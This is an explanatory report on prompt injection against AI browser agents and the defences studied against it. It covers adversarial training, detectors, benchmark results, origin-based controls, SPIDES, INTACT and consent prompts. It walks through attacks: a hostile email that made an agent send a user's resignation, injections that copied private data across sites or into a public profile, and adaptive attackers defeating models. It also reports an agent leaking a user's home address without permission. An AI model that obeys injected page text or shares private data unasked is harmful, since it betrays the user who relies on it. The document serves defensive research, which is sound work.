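A model trained on known attacks may fail against new ones, so some developers use a second AI to invent new attacks. They then train the agent to resist those attacks, a method called adversarial training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, a browser it has since shut down.

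OpenAI used a language model as the attacker and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The attacker proposed an injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the Atlas agent on it and returned a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then used that record to revise the injection, and repeated this several times before choosing a final version. It had an advantage over real attackers because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning.

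The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a hostile email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users.

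The method improves as language models improve, since a better model makes a better attacker. But the agent learns to resist the attacks that this attacker found, and an outsider may look for different ones. OpenAI gave no success rates for the agent before or after the training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped.

### Detectors that scan pages

A detector, also called a classifier, is a separate model that reads each page before the agent acts on it and estimates whether the page contains an injection. Unlike the scam guards in Chrome and Edge, it looks for text aimed at an AI.

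Zhang and colleagues, also from Perplexity, found that many earlier benchmarks consisted of single hostile lines, and that detectors built on such data missed injections in realistic pages. They assembled 14,719 pages modelled on ones that a working browser agent had read, though the injections were still synthetic. Both the clean and the hostile pages included harmless passages that resembled attacks, so a detector couldn't succeed by reacting to suspicious words alone.

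BrowseSafe++, the successor from October 2026, mostly uses injections from live websites. Each of its 38,675 pairs consists of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard. Training penalised a detector for misjudging either page and for failing to score the hostile page higher than the clean one by a set margin. This forces the detector to learn what an injection looks like, when it might otherwise learn which topics or layouts tend to accompany attacks.

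The table shows how well detectors did when they read pages as HTML, the markup a website sends. Half of the test pages contained an injection, so the share of injections caught follows from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 25.3% |
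| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |

The large general models catch most injections but flag many harmless pages, while Opus 5.5 avoids false alarms but misses a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard does well on both measures and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. It is weaker on screenshots, where it catches about 93% of hostile pages and flags 6% of clean ones.

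The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pages an errand takes. If buying the earbuds takes ten harmless pages, and mistakes on different pages are independent, then at these rates BrowseSafe-Guard would interrupt about 13% of purchases and GPT-6 Astra about 79%. The real figures could be lower, because ordinary pages may be easier to judge than the clean pages in the benchmark.

The 98% figure is probably too favourable because of how Chen and colleagues collected the injections. They started with pages flagged by a deployed agent's own classifier or by a list of telltale patterns. Three AI models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and the researchers kept only pages with at least four yes votes out of six. A subtle attack that these checks missed would not be in the benchmark.

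A model can also recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that injection as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on about 2%. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step that can stop the agent.

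### Spotting an injection and spotting a lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that detectors face a harder problem than their scores suggest. Early injections were blunt commands, which models followed because they had never seen them in training. As models learned to refuse, attackers began to write text that resembles the social engineering in scams aimed at people. Such text might look like a routine message from a colleague that gives the agent a plausible reason to pass on some information. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025, and it worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

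Every sentence in such an email can look harmless. To recognize the attack, a detector would have to know that the colleague never asked for the information, or that the procedure in the email doesn't exist. OpenAI concludes that detecting these attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore also limits what a misled agent can do.

Some results from BrowseSafe++ support this view. When Chen and colleagues converted pages from HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, the detection rate for direct commands to ignore earlier instructions fell by about 4 percentage points. It fell by 14 to 16 points for several less direct kinds of attack, including attempts to change the agent's preferences.

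But an agent can often resist a lie without detecting it. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the agent has no reason to send anything to anyone, whether or not the email is genuine. Broad requests make this harder. The email that fooled ChatGPT half of the time did so when the user had asked it to research a topic thoroughly across the day's messages, which made following up on the email look like part of the job. OpenAI therefore advises users to give specific instructions.

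Attacks that require no unusual action are harder to resist this way. Chen and colleagues separated attacks that try to make the agent do something, such as change a setting, from those that only try to alter its answer to the user. When the attacks were revised to suit each model, 8% of the first kind and 41% of the second succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 29% and 81% against GPT-5.5. An agent can notice that it is about to do something nobody requested, but it has no such warning when it is about to include a false statement in an answer the user requested.

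### What current models score

Browser agents have become much harder to hijack within about a year. Saban quotes figures from the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card that show an early part of this improvement. In a browser test where the attacker could try many variations, attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's later tests show the same trend. The rates below are shares of attempts, with ten attempts per scenario. Auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards in Anthropic's products, combines a scan of incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

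| Model | July 2026 test, no safeguards | September 2026 test, no safeguards | September 2026 test, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 2.64% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 followed later in September, and its results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic upgraded Fable again on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

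The zeros are impressive, but by the same calculation that Saban used, no successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.3% in scenarios like these. More importantly, Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the newer models. The results therefore show that auto mode stops attacks designed for an older model, but not how well it would stop an attacker who had studied auto mode itself.

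A safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biological weapons, Anthropic's products pass it from Fable 5.1 to an older model. Those older models answered in about 16% of the browser attempts, but 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened in those sessions. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low severity.

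Comparisons between companies are scarcer. Gray Swan's benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers, covers coding, the use of software tools and graphical interfaces. In the version Anthropic reported in July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September's version, which had more scenarios and attacks, the success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most of the other companies' models, it was between 24% and 53%.

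Anthropic published these comparisons, and Claude did best in them, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the gaps are too wide to be noise. The results don't show that Claude is the safest choice for browsing, because the benchmark has no separate browser category, other companies' products may include further safeguards, and GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### When attackers adapt

A fixed set of attacks makes any defence developed after it look stronger than it is. According to Chen and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that a defence may resist fixed attack texts and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Anthropic cites the Nasr paper to warn about fixed tests.

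In September 2026, Gray Swan trained its AI attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then repeated its coding test on the same 40 scenarios. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and it succeeded at least once in every scenario. The model was the same in both tests, so the first rate was low mostly because the attacker was weak. Scanning the incoming content brought the stronger attacker's success rate down to 18.21%.

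Chen and colleagues found a similar jump in the browser. Across 1,024 tasks, they first used each injection exactly as it had appeared on a live website, and between 0.49% and 4.00% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. They then let an AI attacker read how the agent had responded, rewrite the injection and try again, up to 64 times. The success rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for five other models. The attacker eventually defeated all seven models on more than a quarter of the tasks.

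Anthropic objects that such tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they face and every failed attempt increases the chance that someone will notice. This is a fair point about a company's private system, but someone attacking a consumer browser agent can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account before publishing anything. They still couldn't see the agent's hidden reasoning and might be banned for trying, so the real risk probably lies between the results for fixed and adapted attacks.

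Outside researchers continue to break products on sale. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser extension, in ten days. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but they give little indication of how often one would work.

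### Injections on live websites

Attackers have already put injections on ordinary websites. Chen and colleagues examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Of about 1.09 million suspicious pages, 58,036 contained a real injection, according to their three AI judges. That is 5.3% of the suspicious pages, so the share among all pages must be far smaller.

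The injections appeared on twelve kinds of site, including news articles, forums and shared documents. False policy updates and false requests for verification were common enough that Chen and colleagues added categories for them. In about a quarter of the finished pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page, most often English on a page in another language. An attacker targeting one site's visitors would probably match the language, so many of these injections may be mass-produced.

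Injections in outside content seem to be growing more common. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of them rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and its figure counts detections, many of which may have been harmless or unsuccessful.

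For now, most of these attacks are weak. The injections from live sites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks when Chen and colleagues replayed them, and OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But the adapted versions show that attackers could do much better, and attackers will have more reason to try as agents gain access to more accounts and payment cards.

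### The earbuds purchase under this definition

Resistance to hijacking is the right standard for variant A, in which a review on an honest shop's page contains instructions for the agent. An agent that met this standard would read the review, use what it says about the earbuds, and carry on with the purchase. Current models with their safeguards on would very probably do this if the instructions were like those now found on live sites. A review that its author had already tried out on the same agent would be a harder test.

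The fake shop in variant B works without giving the agent any instructions, so a tester who counts only hijacks would record no successful attack. A detector trained on injections would also find nothing, although a scam guard might detect the shop.

Variants C and D don't involve a hijack either, so an agent with an attack success rate of zero could still sign its user up for a monthly charge or order last year's earbuds.

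## An agent that can do little harm even when it is misled

Under this definition, a browser agent is safe if it can do little harm even after a page has misled it. Its designers assume that some attacks will get past the model's training and the detectors, so they limit the consequences with ordinary program code, which applies the same limits whatever text a page contains. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and some of them will succeed, so the company's software limits the loss by capping how much each customer can receive.

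An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent, such as a review it will read, and a harmful action it can take, such as sending a message. Training and detectors try to limit the influence. Containment restricts the harmful actions, or at least blocks them while untrusted text is influencing the agent.

### What seven agentic browsers allowed

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what seven agentic browsers let their agents read and do. They put test pages of made-up facts on different origins and asked each agent questions it could answer only by reading a particular frame, tab or field. They also asked each agent to type text and to follow instructions on a page. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which let it act on pages.

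| Agent | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed text for the user | Read masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | Asked to switch to Agent Mode | No |
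| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Firefox's agent was the most restricted. When the user clicked a summary button, it received the text of the main page and nothing else about the page. A hostile page could spoil the summary but couldn't make the agent click anything. Claude for Chrome had the most power, because it was an extension with permission to work on every site. It was the only agent that would run its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside a page, even in a frame from another origin. Edge's agent freely read other tabs but didn't seem to detect frames.

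The table records what the agents did, but they may have been able to do more. Firefox's limits came from its software, but some of the other refusals came from a model's training, and a more skilful attacker might get past those. Since then, Microsoft's business edition of Edge has gained an agent that acts on pages, and Atlas has closed.

### How a hijacked agent gets round the same-origin policy

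Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out one full attack, on Atlas in Agent Mode. A user visited a page that contained a frame from another origin and asked the agent for a summary. Text planted on the page led the agent to copy the frame's content into a form, which sent it to the attacker. No script read anything across the two origins, so the same-origin policy did not apply.

The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because sites that show advertisements routinely embed strangers' frames, whereas sites with private data often block other sites from embedding their pages.

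Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, because their agents could read content from both origins and type into a form. The study's simple injections failed against all three, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write better ones. A working injection could also have made these agents forge an action in the user's name by submitting a form on another site.

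In browsers like these, the same-origin policy protects users only as well as the agent resists injection. Chen and colleagues' tests with adapted injections suggest that this protection could be weak against a determined attacker.

An agent's memory can carry information between sites without any injection. Near the end of the study, Comet correctly listed animals from pages that the researchers had visited earlier. If one of those pages had been a phishing page with a false phone number for the user's bank, Comet might later have given the user that number as the real one.

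In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often agents leak data from one site to another. They made imitation pages for ten kinds of private site, such as banks and email services, and five kinds of site that might receive a leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, an agent did a task that involved private data and then visited a page with an injection. Atlas leaked exactly the data the attacker wanted in 99 of 150 runs.

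Some leaks happened without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another origin, and BrowserOS copied private content from the frame into the box every time. When the agent visited two harmless pages one after the other, it leaked nothing.

### Chrome's origin sets and alignment critic

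Parker described Google's approach in December 2025, seven weeks before auto browse launched (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). For each task, the design gives the agent two sets of origins. It can read pages from read-only origins, and it can read, click and type on read-writable ones.

Suppose the agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and adds them to a basket at an online grocer. The recipe site can be read-only, but the grocer has to be read-writable. The user's bank belongs in neither set, so a hijacked agent could not open it, even if the user were signed in there. Chrome also hides from the model any frame whose origin is outside both sets, such as one containing an unrelated advertisement.

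A separate gating function decides whether an origin is relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, and the planning model can't add an origin without the function's approval. Malicious instructions in a recipe could still cause the agent to put the wrong things in the basket, but the agent could pass data only to the few sites the task required.

Chrome checks individual actions with a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic. After the planning model proposes an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a short description of the proposed action, so a page can't give it instructions directly. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and can try something else, and control can return to the user after repeated failures. Chrome also keeps saved passwords away from the model and asks the user before its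 password manager signs in to a site.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. This version put tighter limits on where the agent could act than on what it could read, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Gemini was reading frames from other origins.

By August 2026, the basic design had not changed. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic and says that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but does not mention a separate read-only set. Companies that pay for Chrome's business edition can now apply their rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees. Chrome's history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background.

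The protection depends on how well Chrome judges relevance. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google has not explained how Chrome makes this judgement or how well the judgement withstands malicious input. Iqbal points out that Chrome hides frames by origin, so it doesn't hide an advertisement that a third party's script has written directly into the shop's page.

The critic is deliberately given less information than the planning model. This protects it from injections but limits what it can detect. If the user asked for earbuds and the agent proposes to buy earbuds, the action matches the goal even if the shop is fake.

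### Addresses that could carry private data

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page. If a hijacked agent requests a page or image from an attacker's server and puts private data in the address, the attacker can read that data in the server's log. The agent might load the image in the background, so the user would see nothing unusual.

Allowing only well-known sites does not fully prevent this. Many sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a reputable address and end at the attacker's. A strict list would also block many harmless sites.

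OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) instead describes a check on the exact address, called Safe Url. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds an index of public addresses. The agent can automatically open an address in the index, because the address existed independently of anything the user told the agent. If the address isn't in the index, the agent must try another site or the user must approve the link after a warning. Chrome similarly restricts addresses that the model generates to known public ones.

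OpenAI applied Safe Url to pages and bookmarks that the agent opened in Atlas, and to searches in its Deep Research tool. The check works equally well against clever and crude injections because it doesn't need to recognise an attack. It also catches cases where the model puts private details into an address by mistake.

The guarantee covers only data in the address itself, so other controls have to deal with text that the agent types into a form. The choice of a public page can also reveal something, such as an interest in a particular illness. A public page can still be a scam or contain further injections.

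### SOPGuard and data that crosses between sites

Wang and colleagues' own defence, SOPGuard, covers text that an agent types. It is designed to restore the same-origin policy by tracking where the agent's data came from. SOPGuard labels the content of each page the agent reads with that page's origin. Before the agent writes anything into another page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user to approve the transfer.

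The labels must also follow data that the agent has changed. If the agent reads several payments on a bank's page and works out their average, the result doesn't appear on the page, but it still comes from the bank. SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which earlier data it used, because assuming that everything the agent has read contributed to everything it writes would cause many false alarms.

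Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels assigned by people. They divided the number of origins found in both the answer and the label by the number found in at least one of them, so a perfect answer scored 1. GPT-5.4 and the older OpenAI o3 both scored at least 0.955, even with data from ten origins. SOPGuard stopped every unapproved leak in the benchmark, slowed tasks by 2% to 6%, and had no detectable effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

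The weak point is the model's role in tracking where data came from, which means the protection still depends partly on the model's judgement. A model that a hostile page has tricked into leaking data might also misreport the data's source.

### Why the same-origin policy is a poor fit for agents

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect a user. The policy is a good rule for websites' code, which rarely has a reason to read another site's pages. But an agent often has to use information from one site on another, and it can do serious harm while staying on one site.

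Zverev and colleagues showed that the policy is not sufficient by testing an attack on an imitation social network. A private message contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address, which the site kept private, into the user's public profile. Both the address and the profile belonged to the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked for approval. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

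In one test, an agent had to check whether a discount on a speaker was genuine by taking the product's name from a deals site and entering it into a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the product's name was public and the user had asked for the comparison.

I find the argument convincing. Whether a transfer is harmful depends on who may see the data and who influenced the decision to send it, and an origin is a poor guide to either. A shop's page can contain the shop's prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card, all from one origin.

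### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

SPIDES builds on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. One model plans the task and can act, but never sees untrusted text. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't click or send anything. The planning model refers to this text by a name such as "variable 2", so it can pass the text along without reading it.

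CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, combines this pattern with information-flow control. This method from the 1970s labels data by who may influence or see it and blocks any action that would violate those labels. Zverev and colleagues explain that earlier systems of this kind relied on each tool having a known effect, such as sending an email, and on data arriving with labels. Browsing meets neither condition because a click can follow a link or delete an account, and a browser has little information about who wrote each part of a page.

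SPIDES gets its labels from websites. A user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their pages. The integrity label marks content as trusted if the operator vouches for it and untrusted otherwise, as with customer reviews. The confidentiality label lists who may read the content, which can include the user and any number of origins. SPIDES ignores labels on all other sites and treats everything there as untrusted and public.

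SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the planning model has read so far. The context starts as trusted, with everyone as a permitted reader. SPIDES hides a piece of content if either of these conditions holds:

- The context is trusted and the content is untrusted.
- The context has a permitted reader who may not read the content.

For a context with integrity *I*ctx and readers *R*ctx, SPIDES hides content with integrity *I* and readers *R* when (*I*ctx = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*ctx ⊄ *R*.

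The agent can reveal a hidden value, but the context then takes on that value's restrictions. If the value is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted. If only certain parties may read the value, the context's permitted readers narrow to those who may read both it and the value, *R*ctx ∩ *R*. The labels can only become stricter, so once the agent reads a hostile review, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the task.

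### A page of earbuds with labels

Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop's page for earbuds called Aurora Buds. The page contains the product's name, its £79 price, a review with instructions aimed at the agent, and the last four digits of the user's saved card. The operator labels the review as untrusted and limits the card digits to the user and the shop.

| Content | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the planning model first sees |
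|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price | Trusted | Everyone | The text |
| Latest review | Untrusted | Everyone | "variable 2" |
| Saved card digits | Trusted | User and shop | "variable 3" |

At first, the context is trusted and anyone may read it. The name and price meet both conditions, so the agent sees them. SPIDES hides the review because it is untrusted, and hides the card digits because some of the context's readers are not allowed to see them.

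If the agent reveals the card digits, only the user and the shop may read the context from then on. The context is still trusted, and the review stays hidden. The agent can now click the shop's buy button without asking, because nothing untrusted has influenced the decision.

If the agent reveals the review instead, the context becomes untrusted and SPIDES asks the user to approve any later click at the shop. The agent can avoid this by having the model that has no tools read the review and write a summary for the user. The planning model never reads the summary, so the review can't affect what the agent buys.

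SPIDES applies different rules to different actions:

- **Clicks, navigation and submitted forms on trusted sites** require a trusted context and trusted inputs. The user may have an account on any of these sites, so SPIDES treats each such action as potentially consequential.
- **Actions on other sites, and text typed anywhere without submitting it**, require either a trusted context and inputs, or a destination that may read all the data involved.
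- **Running code** is never allowed, because SPIDES can't predict its effects.

If an action on a page breaks its rule, SPIDES asks the user. The conditions for other sites let the agent send private data to a new site if the context is trusted. This is less lax than it may look, because a trusted context means that no attacker influenced the decision. The user may well have asked the agent to send the data, for example by telling it to enter their address at a new shop.

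These rules stopped the attack on the social network. The agent could type the recovery address into the public profile because both belonged to the same site. But SPIDES blocked the click needed to save the profile, because the hostile message had made the context untrusted. The confidentiality labels alone would not have prevented this leak. Each label lists whole sites as permitted readers, so it can't be used to keep the user's private settings off a public page on the same site.

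### What the tests of SPIDES found

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 imitation websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They themselves labelled the 16 sites on the user's trusted list. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to cause an unauthorised action and half to leak private data.

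When an attacker's instructions reached a model, the testers replaced its response with the actions the attacker wanted, so that a model's resistance couldn't make a defence look better. The test therefore did not measure how easily the models fell for injections. In the six attacks that used false data rather than instructions, the testers let the model respond for itself.

They compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with UCM (Untrusted Content Masking). UCM also hides untrusted content from the planning model, but lets the model receive limited facts about that content, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. The ranges below cover five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

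| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard did badly mostly because many of the attacks were outside its scope. It checks for data that moves between origins, so it doesn't stop a leak within one site or an unwanted purchase. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but 43% to 63% of the attacks that used false data succeeded. For example, if an agent bases a decision on a number in a review, the reviewer can influence the decision by lying about the number.

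The zero for SPIDES mainly confirms that the software follows its rules, because those rules prevent the attacks in the benchmark as long as the labels are correct and the user makes no mistakes. The test assumed an ideal user who refused every request that an attacker had influenced, so it did not measure how well real people handle such requests.

The task completion rates are more informative, because strict rules could easily have made the agent useless. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES completed 86.1% of tasks, compared with 91.1% for an agent without a defence. With Opus 5.5, it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent (67.1% against 58.2%), but this was a side effect of Anthropic's safety filters, which blocked some tasks involving login details or phishing messages. SPIDES had hidden that material from the main model.

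SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. It also roughly doubled the cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task. The agent often decided that it needed to see a hidden value, which suggests that planning without reading untrusted text is harder than the dual-model pattern implies.

### Who would write the labels

The main obstacle to using SPIDES on the real web is that website operators would have to label customer reviews, private details and embedded content, and keep the labels correct as their pages changed. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers, and argue that the work would not be a large burden for most operators.

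Iqbal is more sceptical. Sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and third-party scripts add and change elements while a page is loading or open. A site's operator can't label content in advance if it doesn't know what a third party will add. Iqbal also cites a test of UCM in which one wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on instructions to the model.

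SPIDES has a similar weakness, because it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the shop forgot to label its reviews, the planning model would read them and its context would still count as trusted. The opposite default would be safer but would hide most of the page on any site that had not finished labelling its content.

Users also have to choose their list of trusted sites well. SPIDES assumes that they have accounts only on those sites. If they leave out a shop where they have an account, SPIDES treats their private details there as public and applies weaker rules to purchases. If they add a dishonest site, its operator can label an attack as trusted. Public databases of reputable sites could supply a starting list, but a long one would include many sites whose operators had never added labels.

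### INTACT and planning one element at a time

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, needs no help from websites. As a page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element and marks everything that came from a third party. It also works out what each element can do under the browser's normal rules, and the harness rejects any step that the element doesn't allow.

INTACT then shows the planning model one element at a time. With each element, the model gets the user's request and a log of the steps so far, but none of the text from other elements. Suppose a user wants to search a shop for paper towels. The model types "paper towels" into the search box. When it reaches the search button, it can tell from the log that it has just typed into the same form and should now click. A hostile review can't redirect that click, because the model doesn't see the review when it considers the button.

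The planning model still has to find the right part of a page, so other model calls read larger pieces of it and choose where to look. An attacker could use these calls to lead the agent to the wrong part of the page and make the task fail, but the calls can't propose an action. The harness, not the model, links each step to the element that prompted it and asks the user before any step on third-party content.

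Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real webpages, each with one attack added, and instructed the model to obey any injection it read. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed the attack on 73.1% of pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks got past the planner, and none led to more than a request for the user's consent.

Nearly all of these attacks used the attacker's own form fields or buttons as bait. A "continue" button can look like a natural next step when the model sees it alone. Some attacks included instructions to copy private data from elsewhere on the page into such a field. None obtained the data, because the model could not see it while considering the field. On ordinary pages, INTACT's plans would have needed no consent for 979 of the 1,091 tasks.

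The same isolation prevents the planner from comparing values in different elements, so it can't pick the cheapest of ten earbuds from a list. Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, counting the 40 for which an AI judge approved only the conventional planner's plan. But the judge reached a verdict on both planners' plans for only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those. Nobody carried out the plans, so the share of tasks that would fail in practice is uncertain.

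INTACT is also slow. It took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running many of the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The extra model use added only about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each task.

SPIDES can distinguish a shop's own text from a customer's review, but only if the shop labels them. INTACT works on existing sites and detects third-party scripts that a shop may not know about, but it assumes the site operator is honest and treats everything the shop itself serves as the shop's own.

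### The earbuds purchase under this definition

In variant A, Chrome's origin sets would keep an agent hijacked by the review out of the user's inbox, as long as Chrome didn't classify email as relevant to buying earbuds. The shop has to be read-writable, so only the critic could stop the agent from adding a different item to the basket. SPIDES would hide the review if the shop had labelled it. INTACT would misclassify the review as the shop's own text, but the review still wouldn't be in the model's input for the decision whether to click the buy button.

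The fake shop in variant B is harder to contain, because the errand gives the agent a reason to enter card details there. Chrome may well classify an electronics shop as relevant to a request for earbuds. INTACT does not protect against a dishonest site operator. SPIDES would treat the whole shop as untrusted, so an agent that had read the shop's pages would need the user's approval to enter card details labelled for the real shop only. A user who also believed the shop was real would probably give it. If the user had typed the card details into the request, SPIDES would count them as public and let the agent send them.

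In variant C, the ticked subscription box is the shop's own content, so SPIDES and INTACT would both accept it. In variant D, the agent picks the wrong model of earbuds without any untrusted influence. A cap like the one on refunds, such as a payment card that allowed a single charge of up to £80, would block the later monthly payments in variant C, but it would still let the agent pay £74 for last year's earbuds in variant D.

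## An agent that asks before it acts

In variant D, the user might notice that the earbuds are the wrong model if the agent showed them the order before paying. Safety here means consent, so the agent takes no consequential action and passes on no sensitive data unless its user knows about it and approves.

OpenAI describes it as a "core security expectation" that potentially dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards". This is slightly weaker than requiring consent, because a product could meet it by notifying the user and running an automatic check, without asking for approval.

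Consent matters for data as well as money. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house.

### Permission, confirmation and supervision

Companies that sell agents often promise that the user stays in control. This can mean that the user gives permission in advance, confirms each important action, or supervises the agent while it works.

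A user can give an agent permission before a task begins, for example by connecting an email account or choosing "always allow" for a type of action. This avoids interruptions, but the user has to foresee what the agent will need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that asking for permission at installation works only if the app's needs are known by then. An agent's data needs often become clear only during the task.

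A company can't easily set the rules for everyone either. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would hinder someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it would still let the agent send the passport details of someone who never wants to share them.

The agent asks for confirmation just before it acts. By then it has found the shop, the item and the price, so the user has much more information to decide with. But the user has to be available, and each request interrupts whatever else they are doing.

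Supervision means the user can watch the agent, stop it or undo what it has done. Someone who watches every step saves little time by using an agent, and only some actions can be undone. A user can empty a shopping basket and perhaps cancel an order, but can't take back a home address that a stranger has already read.

### What Chrome asks about

Chrome's agent relies mainly on confirmations. According to Parker, it asks the user at these points:

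- before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or personal medical information
- before Chrome's password manager signs in to a site
- before it completes a purchase, makes a payment, sends a message or takes another consequential action

In the last case, the agent may ask for permission or leave the final step to the user.

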